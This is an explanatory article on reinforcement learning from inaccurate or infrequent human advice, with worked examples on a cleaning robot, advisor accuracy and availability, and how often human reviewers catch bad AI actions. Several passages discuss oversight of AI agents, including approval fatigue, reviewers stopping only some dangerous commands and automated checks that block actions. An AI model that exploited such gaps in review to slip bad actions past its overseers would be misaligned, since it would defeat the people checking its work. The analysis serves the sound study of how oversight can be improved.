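# Learning from Unreliable Human Advice and Human Review of AI Actions

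## Background: how agents learn from trial and error and from people

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for their results. People can speed up this learning by advising the agent. Once an AI system is in use, people can also review its actions and stop the bad ones. In both roles, people make mistakes and are often busy or absent. The value of their help depends on how often they are right, how often they are available, and how the system handles their mistakes.

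### Learning a route by trial and error

In a simple example, a cleaning robot starts in one corner of a room divided into twelve squares. Its charging dock is in another corner, and an open stairwell lies between them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | | |
| **2** | | | | |
| **1** | start | stairwell | stairwell | dock |

Each square is a *state*, and the robot has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. After each action the robot receives a *reward*: −1 for an ordinary move, +10 for reaching the dock and −100 for falling down the stairwell. The run ends at the dock or the stairwell. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, often a set of probabilities. The best policy here goes up once, right three times and down once.

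To find that route, the robot needs to estimate each action's long-run value, called its *Q-value*, because a reward measures only a single step. The Q-value is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, moving down from D2 is worth 10, moving right from C2 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and so on back to the start, where moving up is worth about 3.1 and moving right is worth −100.

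The robot begins without these numbers and has to estimate them. One standard method is Q-learning, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, write as an update after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the current state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate.

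Suppose that all Q-values start at zero, that α is 0.5, and that the robot happens to take the best route on its first attempt. The final move into the dock then has a value of 5. Each of the four earlier moves lost a point and led to a square whose values were still zero, so its value drops to −0.5. At the start square, the move towards the dock therefore has a lower value than the untried move into the stairwell, which is still at zero. Repeating the good route would correct this slowly. On a second identical run, the value of moving right from C2 rises to 1.5, but information about the dock moves back at most one square per run and cannot reach the start before the fifth run.

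This is why agents need *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain, and why exploration is slow. Nine squares with four moves each give 36 Q-values. One of those moves reaches the dock and three lead into the stairwell, so a robot that learns only from its own experience has to fall three times to learn about all three. The robot can also fall after it has learned the best route if it keeps exploring. A common rule picks a random action some small share of the time, say one move in ten. The best route passes through three squares that have a fatal move, and the robot has a 2.5% chance of taking that move at each, so about 7% of runs would end in the stairwell.

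An agent that falls in a simulator does no damage, but mistakes in the real world can be harmful. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, and that this assumption lets an algorithm try everything.

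### What a person can contribute

Someone who can see the stairwell could spare the robot most of this. The simplest help is *evaluative feedback*, a judgment of an action already taken. For example, the robot moves from B2 to B3 and the person presses a button for "wrong". *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) points out that the person need not know the solution, only recognise a good or bad result. Evaluative feedback is harder to give when the robot acts quickly. According to Knox and Stone, people can label individual actions when the steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. Late feedback can then be matched to the wrong action.

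*Action advice*, such as "go right", comes before the move. It carries more information than "right" or "wrong", which conveys at most one bit. Naming one of n possible actions conveys up to log₂(n) bits, or two bits for the robot's four moves. But the advisor has to know the correct move ahead of time. Bignold and colleagues also note that an agent may never find the best policy if it never tries the actions that a mistaken advisor rules out. Corrective feedback falls between the two forms because it marks a past action as wrong and names the right one.

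In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task, for instance by steering the robot to the dock while it records each move. Some tasks are too hard for most people to demonstrate. Few can fly a helicopter, even in simulation, but many can tell a good flight from a bad one. To give a *preference*, a person only has to compare two results, such as two routes or two answers from a chatbot, and pick the better one. Developers of language models rely heavily on such comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes between learning from feedback and learning from demonstrations, which people usually supply in advance rather than while the agent is learning.

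People can also act directly on the robot's behaviour. In an *intervention*, a person watching the robot takes over the controls or blocks a move towards the stairwell. With *approval*, the system proposes an action and waits for the person to say yes.

A designer can choose the form of a person's advice separately from how the algorithm uses it, though the literature often blurs the two. Bignold and colleagues pair evaluative feedback with *reward shaping*, which adds human feedback to the reward from the task, and action advice with *policy shaping*, which treats human feedback as direct evidence about the best action. In *Policy Shaping*, however, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues use "right" and "wrong" labels on past actions, a form of evaluative feedback, as evidence about which action is best, without turning them into reward.

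### Accuracy and availability

An advisor can give wrong advice or no advice, and Griffith and colleagues use a separate parameter for each problem. *Accuracy*, C, which they call consistency, is the probability that advice is correct when given. *Availability*, L, which they call likelihood, is the probability that the advisor gives any advice at a given opportunity. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) lists both among the traits of human advisors. It says that inaccurate advice usually comes from confusion, poor knowledge, noise or malice, while an unavailable advisor may be away or answer too late.

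Neither number determines the other. Suppose an engineer comments on one in ten of a robot's moves and is right 95% of the time (L = 0.1, C = 0.95). Over 1,000 moves, she makes about 95 correct comments and 5 wrong ones. An attendant who comments on every move and is right 60% of the time (L = 1, C = 0.6) makes about 600 correct comments and 400 wrong ones. The attendant gives about six times as much correct advice as the engineer, but also about eighty times as much wrong advice.

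Which of them is more useful depends on the task. If the robot passes the same square many times and the attendant's errors are independent, the errors average out and the volume of advice helps. For a move that the robot can make only once, the engineer is a much better guide, if she is there.

### Counting what review catches

When people review the actions of a system in use, the *review rate* (r), the share of actions that a person checks, replaces availability. Two numbers replace accuracy, because a reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. The *catch rate* (d) is the share of reviewed bad actions that the reviewer stops, and the *false-block rate* (f) is the share of reviewed good actions that the reviewer stops. The *error rate* (p) is the share of the AI system's proposed actions that are wrong or harmful.

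The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposed actions when the reviewer checks a random sample, with p = 5%, r = 20%, d = 70% and f = 10%.

| | Bad actions | Good actions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Run without review | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Reviewed and stopped | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Reviewed and allowed | 3 | 171 | 174 |
| Run in total | 43 | 931 | 974 |

An agent proposes N actions, of which a fraction p are bad, and a person reviews a fraction r of both the good and the bad ones. If the reviewer stops a fraction d of the bad actions they review and wrongly stops a fraction f of the good ones, then N × p × (1 − r × d) bad actions still run and N × (1 − p) × r × f good ones are stopped. For example, if there are 50 bad actions and nobody reviews 40 of them, a fairly careful reviewer who stops 7 of the other 10 still lets 3 through, so 43 bad actions run.

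A single accuracy figure would be misleading. This reviewer judges 178 of the 200 actions correctly, or 89%. Someone who approved all 200 without reading them would judge 190 correctly, or 95%, but would miss all 10 that they should have rejected.

### Advice during learning and review in use

A learning agent can recover from bad advice. Suppose an advisor wrongly tells the robot to go up from B2. The detour through the top row takes two extra moves, so the robot collects less reward. If it keeps trying alternatives, its Q-value for going right eventually exceeds its Q-value for going up. Some algorithms are designed to reduce the agent's reliance on advice over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) introduced one that gives the trainer more influence in situations that have recently had training and slowly withdraws that influence when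 the training stops, so the agent eventually learns from the task reward alone.

Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough time, feedback alone will identify the best policy as long as L is above zero and C is not exactly 0.5. They assume, however, that the person knows the right answer and that noise only occasionally corrupts the feedback. An advisor who holds a false belief about the stairwell will repeat the same error at every visit, so more feedback will not correct it.

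Review in use offers no such second chance. If the robot at C2 proposes to move down and the reviewer approves, the robot falls, and better behaviour later does not undo the fall. Unless someone changes the system or the review, another 43 bad actions can be expected to get through in the next 1,000.

An overwritten scratch file is easy to restore even if a reviewer missed the mistake, but an agent learning on real equipment can do permanent damage on its first day. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* studies an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks a mentor for help. Under the paper's assumptions, chiefly that knowledge carries over between similar states, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help. Because a capable mentor may be expensive or absent, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has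 no mentor but can abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of zero, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 and can lead to unlimited losses.

In both teaching and reviewing, a person's effect depends on how often they are present multiplied by how often they are correct. The share of opportunities at which a learner receives correct advice is L × C, and the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops is r × d. The reviewer in the table, who checks a fifth of the actions and catches 70% of the bad ones among them, stops 7 of the 50 bad actions. A reviewer who checks every action but catches only 14% of the bad ones also stops 7. Reviewing more actions therefore helps little if the reviewer's attention falls as fast as the workload grows.

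### From the Advice Taker to permission prompts

Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of teaching a machine by talking to it back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people could teach a machine the way they normally teach a child. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) described an "Advice Taker" that would learn from what people told it. Around 1980, Hayes-Roth and colleagues built the first working system of this kind, a card-playing program that took advice as written rules. They divided advice-taking into five steps, including receiving the advice, storing it in a usable form and, last, judging its worth.

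In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer advise their neural-network Q-learner at any point in training, and the agent refined that advice through later experience. They reported significant gains in reward "given good advice", which leaves open what bad advice would do.

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", relied entirely on a person's feedback. The agent ignores any reward from the task, builds a model of the trainer's approval, and takes the action it predicts the trainer will approve of most. When the trainer gives no feedback, the model stays the same, since the person may have stopped paying attention. In Tetris, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned alone. TAMER agents typically learned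 faster than agents trained on the task reward but levelled off at a lower score, because they depended on one teacher. Researchers therefore combined human feedback with task reward. In 2013 Griffith and colleagues tested such combinations with a simulated advisor in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, varying how often its feedback was correct (C) and how often it gave feedback (L).

People who use agents built on language models now approve actions every day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. This led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped looking closely at what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. After this finding, the company made an automated check the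 default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

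## Measuring how accurate and how available the advisor is

A designer can measure both numbers directly on a task where they already know the best action, such as the cleaning robot's route to its dock. They let the agent run and record, for each opportunity to give advice, whether the advisor spoke and whether the advice matched the best action. If an advisor comments on 100 of 400 moves and 90 of the comments are correct, L is 0.25 and C is 0.9.

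These are estimates from a sample. If errors are independent, the 95% margin on C is

± 1.96 × √(C(1 − C)/n)

where n is the number of comments. For 90 correct comments out of 100, this gives about 6 percentage points, so the advisor's true accuracy probably lies between 84% and 96%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 comments. The same formula works for L, with opportunities in place of comments. Errors that share a cause widen the margin, because ten wrong comments that come from one misunderstanding tell the designer little more than one would.

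### A trial with twenty novices

Bignold and colleagues measured how accurate and how available twenty university students with no experience of machine learning were as advisors. The students taught an agent to solve mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up to its goal and must rock back and forth to build up speed. The best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. The researchers explained this solution to every student in a five-minute introduction.

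Ten students then gave evaluative feedback by pressing one key to approve the agent's last action or another to disapprove. The other ten gave action advice by pressing a key for left or right, which the agent always obeyed. The students had half a second per step to respond and could adjust this window by 25%. Each student trained one agent for a single run and stopped when they thought it had learned or when they got tired. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) list the average rates, which they used to build simulated advisors for other agents.

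| | Evaluative feedback | Action advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (C) | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Availability (L) | 26.9% | 47.3% |
| Steps with correct advice (L × C) | 13% | 45% |

The gap in accuracy is much too large to be due to chance, even with ten people per group. The gap in availability is less certain. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ, was 0.11, and researchers usually require 0.05 or less. Because the sample was small, Bignold and colleagues raised their threshold to 0.1146, so they counted this gap as significant. That threshold is exactly the p-value of the weakest result they called significant.

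The students also gave very little advice, averaging 9.15 advised steps each. The action-advice group advised on more than twice as many steps as the evaluative group. The evaluative group therefore gave at most about 60 labels in total, so the 48.5% has a margin of error of at least 12 points. The study also used just one task, an easy one with a simple rule for the right answer, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to other tasks.

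A yes/no label that is right about half the time provides almost no information. If both kinds of error are equally likely, a label that is right with probability C carries at most 1 − H(C) bits, where H(C) = −C log₂ C − (1 − C) log₂(1 − C). That is up to 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy but less than a thousandth of a bit at 48.5%, so it would take about 800 labels at 48.5% to match one at 90%.

### Did the people or the timing cause the low accuracy?

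The students probably knew the right answers, since both groups heard the same explanation and the group that gave action advice was almost always correct. Bignold and colleagues suggest that delay caused the errors in evaluative feedback. If a student takes too long to press the key, the program applies the input to the next step. Late action advice is usually still correct because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. But late evaluative feedback applies to a different action from the one the student judged, and it may be wrong because an untrained agent picks its actions largely at random.

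The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Action advice was least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while errors in evaluative feedback had no obvious pattern. The evaluative labels were also about as accurate as labels that ignored the agent's action. The students who gave them approved 66% of the actions they judged. If the agent chose the best action about 45% of the time, someone who approved 66% of actions at random would be right 48.5% of the time.

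Delay could explain the whole gap, though, only if nearly every label were late. If a student always judges correctly and late labels are right half the time by luck, accuracy is still 75% when half the labels are late, and it falls to 50% only when all of them are. This is possible with a half-second window. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical delay of human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert), people chose a robot's next action on a tablet, and their median response time was between about 1.2 and 2.6 seconds, depending on the decision. But evaluative feedback may also be harder to give, since the person has to judge every action afresh instead of following a rule.

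The trial did not separate these explanations, but a designer can do so by pausing the agent until the person answers, or by scoring the log again with every label moved back one step, then two. If accuracy rises sharply, the interface caused the errors. The designer can then correct for the delay in software. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes two ways to do this, using either a fixed delay setting or an estimate of how each trainer's delays are distributed.

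Some delays last much longer than a reaction time. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervised simulated vehicles and took over when something went wrong. Sometimes they did not react in time, or saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. Agents learned less from late interventions. If the supervisor takes over just before the car hits a tree, the agent learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road. The log should therefore record when the mistake began as well as when the person responded.

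### Praise, shifting standards and fatigue

People who give evaluative feedback tend to praise more than they criticise. In the mountain-car trial, the share of positive feedback averaged 66% and ranged from 57% to 100% across students. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) found an average of 70% among 18 people who taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. Most of them already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly, so its progress does not explain the bias. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Many also used rewards to show the robot what to do next, for example by praising an empty bowl that was still on the shelf, but the learning algorithm treated these rewards as feedback on what the robot had just done.

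Because of this bias, an advisor's measured accuracy depends on how good the agent is. Suppose an advisor approves 95% of good actions and 60% of bad ones. When the agent is wrong 80% of the time, the advisor's accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%. Once the agent is right 80% of the time, the same advisor's accuracy is 84%. It is therefore better to measure accuracy separately for good and bad actions.

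People's standards also shift during training. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog and score each of its steps from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour was scripted so that everyone saw the same mediocre route in the final run. People who had previously watched the dog behave badly gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among those who had already seen the mediocre route and −10.8 among those who had seen the best one. Many people evidently use "right" to mean "better than before", and a designer who judges their feedback against the best action will count this as an error.

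Availability changes over time too. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, several earlier studies found that trainers gave less feedback as training went on. They may have been tired or felt that an improving agent needed fewer comments. In the cake-baking study, however, Thomaz and colleagues saw feedback increase over the first three quarters of training, apparently because people realised that their feedback was working. A single L for the whole session would hide either trend, so the designer should calculate it for each stage.

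Bignold and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent's repeated questions frustrated and bored its teachers, some of whom reported that they would "turn their brain off". People in that state may still answer, so L can stay high while C falls.

Errors often cluster in particular states. Scherf and colleagues asked 28 people to help a robot sort blue and orange objects into boxes with matching colours, but the correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could sense. The participants gave mostly good advice about picking objects up and much worse advice about where to put them. An overall accuracy figure would make this advice look moderately reliable everywhere, when it was nearly always right in some states and often wrong in others.

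### Estimating accuracy without known answers

These measurements require knowing the best action, and a designer who knew the best action in every state would not need a learning agent. On the real task, the designer has to estimate accuracy from the advice itself.

The simplest method is to ask the same question twice. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a consistency score as the share of answers that stay the same in a second round. If there are two possible answers and the advisor's errors are independent, both answers match with probability

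m = C² + (1 − C)²

An advisor who repeats 82% of their answers is therefore 90% accurate, assuming they are right more often than wrong. But people may remember their first answer, and someone with a false belief will give the same wrong answer both times, so the paper also compares each person's answers with an expert's.

Comparing several advisors gives more information. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl answer the same yes/no questions independently. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of them, Ana and Carl on 58%, and Ben and Carl on 56%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If each advisor is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" questions, each of these numbers is the product of the two advisors' values of 2C − 1. For Ana,

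(2C − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

so her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Carl, all without a single known answer.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general method, developed for medical records, where doctors may disagree about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. The method allows more than two answers and estimates each person's error rates separately for each true answer, so it also captures a bias towards praise. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate the error rates, then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

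The result can differ from the majority label. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Three people label one item, and the table shows how often each says "1".

| | Says "1" when the truth is 1 | Says "1" when the truth is 2 | Label for this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 75% | 40% | 1 |
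| Second person | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Third person | 90% | 20% | 2 |

If the truth is 1, the probability of this case is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. If the truth is 2, it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Category 2 is therefore about eight times as likely, even though two of the three people chose category 1. The first two people often choose 1 when the truth is 2, and the third rarely chooses 2 when the truth is 1.

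### When advisors share a mistake

The basic Dawid-Skene method assumes that people make errors independently of each other, given the true answer. Suppose three advisors all believe that colour decides where an object goes, and this belief gives them the same wrong answer on 10% of questions. On the other 90%, each is independently right 95% of the time. Their real accuracy is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. But each pair agrees on 91% of questions, so the calculation used for Ana would give an accuracy of 95.5%. This estimate is too high because the mistakes they share count as agreement.

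Asking more people with the same belief makes this worse. If a reviewer approves 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, each approval should multiply the odds that an answer is correct by four, so three independent approvals should multiply them by 64. But if a shared bias would have led all three reviewers to approve the answer even if it were wrong, their approvals are no evidence that it is correct. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods that assume independent judgments can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when reviewers share a persistent bias. Under some conditions, no number of repeated checks can reveal the mistake. Asking someone for a new label, instead of asking whether the existing one looks right, can sometimes reveal it.

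Hesitation is not a dependable warning of bad advice either. When Scherf and colleagues told people that weight mattered and gave them unfamiliar objects, those people took a median of 2.6 seconds to give sorting advice, about twice as long as for other advice. But people who wrongly believed that colour mattered, and who got no feedback on the results, gave sorting advice slightly faster than other advice.

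A small set of questions with known answers is the best protection, if it includes situations where people are likely to share a false belief. Testing reviewers with seeded errors relies on the same idea. Known answers can also be used to correct the judgments of weaker advisors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) studied panels of language models acting as judges and found that a limited number of known answers was usually better used to calibrate the whole panel than to select its most accurate members.

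### Simulated advisors

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and the participants learn from one run to the next. Researchers therefore often use a simulated advisor, a program that already knows a solution to the task and gives advice at the L and C they choose. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* describes 36 such advisors for mountain car, one for every combination of accuracy and availability from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, each used in 100 experiments. No group of people could provide 3,600 comparable runs or keep their accuracy at exactly 60% while their availability changed. Researchers can also give a simulated advisor a delay, a bias towards praise or gaps in knowledge, one at a time.

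The program needs a solution in advance, so it can only help test agents on tasks that someone has already solved. The usual model of errors is also too simple. Bignold and colleagues gave their simulated advisors the accuracy measured in the trial, but the program inserted wrong advice at random. The students' wrong action advice clustered in the middle of the valley. Bignold and colleagues also created "pessimistic" advisors by halving the measured rates, which reduced the accuracy of evaluative feedback from 48.5% to 24%. The less accurate labels do more harm to an agent that believes them, but an agent that learned to reverse them would be right 76% of the time and could get about 300 times as much information from each label as it could at 48.5%.

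Real people can also differ from the model in ways its designer did not anticipate. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted clips of an agent's behaviour into rating classes, and some put only one clip in certain classes. The paper warns that methods tested only on simulated feedback may fail with real people. A designer can reduce this risk by measuring a few real advisors, building their delays and typical mistakes into the simulation, and then testing the finished agent with different people.

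## Estimating what inaccurate and infrequent advice will cost

With estimates of C and L, a designer can work out roughly how long an agent will take to learn something from an advisor and whether the advice is worth having. In the simplest case, the agent collects "right" and "wrong" labels on one action in one state, such as moving right from B2, and uses the majority label.

### How many labels a majority vote needs

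Suppose that each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others, and that C is above one half. The majority misleads the agent only if no more than half of the labels are correct. For that to happen, the share of correct labels has to fall short of its expected value, C, by at least C − ½. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, puts the probability of a shortfall of t or more among n labels at no more than exp(−2nt²). Setting t = C − ½ gives

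probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−n(2C − 1)²/2)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ 2 ln(20) / (2C − 1)² ≈ 6 / (2C − 1)²

2C − 1 measures how much better than chance the advisor is. It is 0 for an advisor who flips a coin and 1 for one who is always right. Because the advisor comments on only a share L of the agent's visits to the state, the agent needs about n/L visits to collect n labels.

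| Accuracy (C) | Edge (2C − 1) | Labels by the formula | Labels by exact calculation | Visits at L = 0.25, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 17 | 7 | 68 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 150 | about 65 | 600 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 600 | about 270 | 2,400 |

The formula overestimates the number of labels needed. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives less than half as many, but the numbers in both columns rise steeply as C approaches one half.

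Halving availability doubles the wait, while halving the edge quadruples it. An advisor whose accuracy falls from 80% to 65% has lost half their edge, and the agent then needs 67 labels instead of 17. A better interface that doubled the edge would cut the wait to a quarter, while a second shift of advisors that doubled availability would only halve it. In the earlier comparison, the formula gives 80 visits for the engineer (L = 0.1, C = 0.95) and 150 for the attendant (L = 1, C = 0.6), even though the attendant comments ten times as often.

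These figures are for one question. To be 95% sure of the answers for all nine squares of the robot's room, the agent has to divide the 5% risk of error among them, which raises the requirement at C = 0.8 from 17 labels per square to 29. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) derives the same inverse-square law for paid online workers. It advises against using majority vote to label a whole data set, because of the cost, but recommends it for producing a small set of trusted answers to test the workers with.

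A plain majority vote also wastes information when some advisors are much better than others. Suppose one advisor in five is always right and the rest guess. Their average accuracy on yes/no questions is 60%, so the formula gives 150 labels per question. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves that the number of labels majority voting needs grows with 1/q², where q measures the crowd's quality and equals 0.2 in this example. For a method that works out which advisors are reliable, the number grows only with 1/q.

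### Does advice have to be right more than half the time?

A common claim is that advice helps whenever it is more than 50% accurate. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, drew this conclusion about an agent that searched for an object in mazes modelled on the game Minecraft. Their simulated advisor judged every possible action as good or bad. Because there were only two possible answers, an advisor with 50% accuracy was just guessing, and the agent did about as well as one without advice.

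The threshold is different when the advisor names one of k actions. If the errors fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong actions, the advisor names each of them with probability (1 − C)/(k − 1). The best action collects the most votes in the long run if C is larger than this, which simplifies to

C > 1/k

For the robot's four moves, the threshold is 25%. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves the corresponding result for crowds. With k possible labels, the error of a majority vote tends to zero as the number of workers grows, if their average accuracy is above 1/k.

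An advisor who is right only 40% of the time can therefore still teach the robot its best move. If they name each of the three wrong moves 20% of the time, the best move has an average lead of 20 points over each rival. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that lead gives

n ≥ 2 ln((k − 1)/0.05) / (C − w)²

where w is the probability that the advisor names the most popular wrong action. Here that comes to 205 pieces of advice.

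An even spread of errors is the most favourable case. Suppose the advisor mistakes the stairwell for a ramp, and at C2 says "right" 40% of the time and "down" 60% of the time. Following the majority of the advice then sends the robot down the stairs, although 40% is well above the 25% threshold for evenly spread errors. The majority is right only if the advisor names the best action more often than any single wrong one. If every error names the same wrong action, the threshold goes back up to 50%.

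Accuracy figures for judgments and action advice are also not comparable. Lin and colleagues' program turned judgments into action advice by choosing at random among the actions that the advisor called good. If one of the robot's four moves is right, judgments that are 60% accurate would produce the right recommendation only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Obeying advice or weighing it as evidence

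All these thresholds apply to an agent that collects advice and looks for the most frequent answer. Many agents simply do what the advisor says, so the relevant comparison is between the advice and the action they would otherwise have chosen. If all mistakes are equally bad, obeying helps only where the advisor is right more often than the agent.

The value of an advisor changes during training. A new robot that moves at random picks the best of its four moves 25% of the time, so an advisor with 80% accuracy helps a lot. Once the robot has learned the route but still makes one move in ten at random, it picks the best move 92.5% of the time. Obeying the same advisor on a quarter of its moves lowers this to 89%. If the wrong advice is spread evenly over the three wrong moves, the share of runs that end in the stairwell rises from about 7% to about 10%. If wrong advice always names the most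 harmful move, the share rises to 19%.

An agent that weighs advice as evidence does not need an advisor who is better than itself. If an advisor names the best move 40% of the time and each wrong move 20% of the time, then by Bayes' rule each piece of advice doubles the odds of the named move against any other. An agent with no prior preference would lean towards the named move. An agent whose own experience made another move twenty times as likely to be best would still prefer that move, but only by ten to one. Advice used this way helps whenever what the advisor says depends on which move is best.

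It is hard to know how accurate an advisor is. A yes/no label from an advisor with 60% accuracy should multiply the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. If the agent believes the same advisor is 90% accurate, it multiplies those odds by 9, and a few wrong labels can then outweigh much of the agent's own experience.

Agents built on language models can also follow advice when they have the facts to reject it. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) gave three models the task of reaching targets on a map. Two of them, Command A and GPT-4.1-mini, reached more targets unaided when they had the full map, but missed some of those targets when the researchers added misleading directions to the same map. The misleading directions did harm when their first step differed from that of the correct route, and helped when the two routes started out together. These comparisons involved different maps, so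 the first step's role still needs a test on a fixed task.

### Experiments that vary accuracy and availability

Griffith and colleagues compared four combinations of accuracy and availability. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2018) tried many more and added a third quantity, obedience, which is the probability that the learner follows the advice it receives. Their simulated robot had to wipe a table and could choose from seven actions. It earned 1 point for finishing. An unrecoverable error, such as reaching for a second object with its hand full, lost it 1 point and ended the run.

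When learners received advice on a quarter of the steps, those whose advisor was 80% accurate did about as well as learners without advice. Those whose advisor was 95% accurate did about as well as learners with a perfect advisor. Giving advice on every step instead of a quarter of them made little difference, and it slightly reduced the reward when the advisor was 75% accurate. When accuracy was low, learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than those that followed all of it.

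Here, a robot could benefit from much less accurate advice by weighing it than by obeying it. With seven actions and evenly spread errors, advice is informative above 14% accuracy, but obeying it broke even only at around 80%. The robot explored on one step in ten, so once it had learned the task, it would pick the best action about 91% of the time without advice. Obeying an advisor who is 80% accurate therefore helps the robot early in training and holds it back later, and the two effects can roughly cancel over the whole of training.

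A more recent study, *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025), found lower thresholds. It tested 25 combinations of advice accuracy and frequency, each ranging from 20% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and repeated each combination 50 times. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid, and the goal moved every ten runs. The agent obeyed a simulated teacher that had trained on the current goal.

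| | Average reward | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| C and L both 20% | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| C and L both 60% | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| C and L both 100% | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Mesto and Cruz conclude that teaching worked only when accuracy and availability were both at least 60%. Accuracy mattered more, accounting for 31% of the variation in reward, compared with 21% for availability. Because they tested in steps of 20 percentage points, the true thresholds could lie between 40% and 60%.

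The experiment's design also explains much of the result. Wrong advice always named the action the teacher rated worst. In an open grid, that action is usually a step away from the goal, so it cancels a correct step. An agent that gets advice on every move then advances an average of 2C − 1 squares per move, where C is the accuracy of the advice. At 60% accuracy it advances one square every five moves, and below 50% it drifts backwards. The goal also moved, so the agent learned almost nothing unaided, and following bad advice could not make its performance much worse.

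The learning method can matter as much as the error rate. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* simulated noisy ratings by moving a share of them into a neighbouring class. With 80% of the ratings moved, its new method performed about as well as an older method with 10% moved. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent still learned effectively from verbal feedback that was only 70% accurate, compared with 50% for random feedback. The paper attributes this to a term in the training objective that limits how far each update can change the agent.

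### Random errors average out, but systematic errors do not

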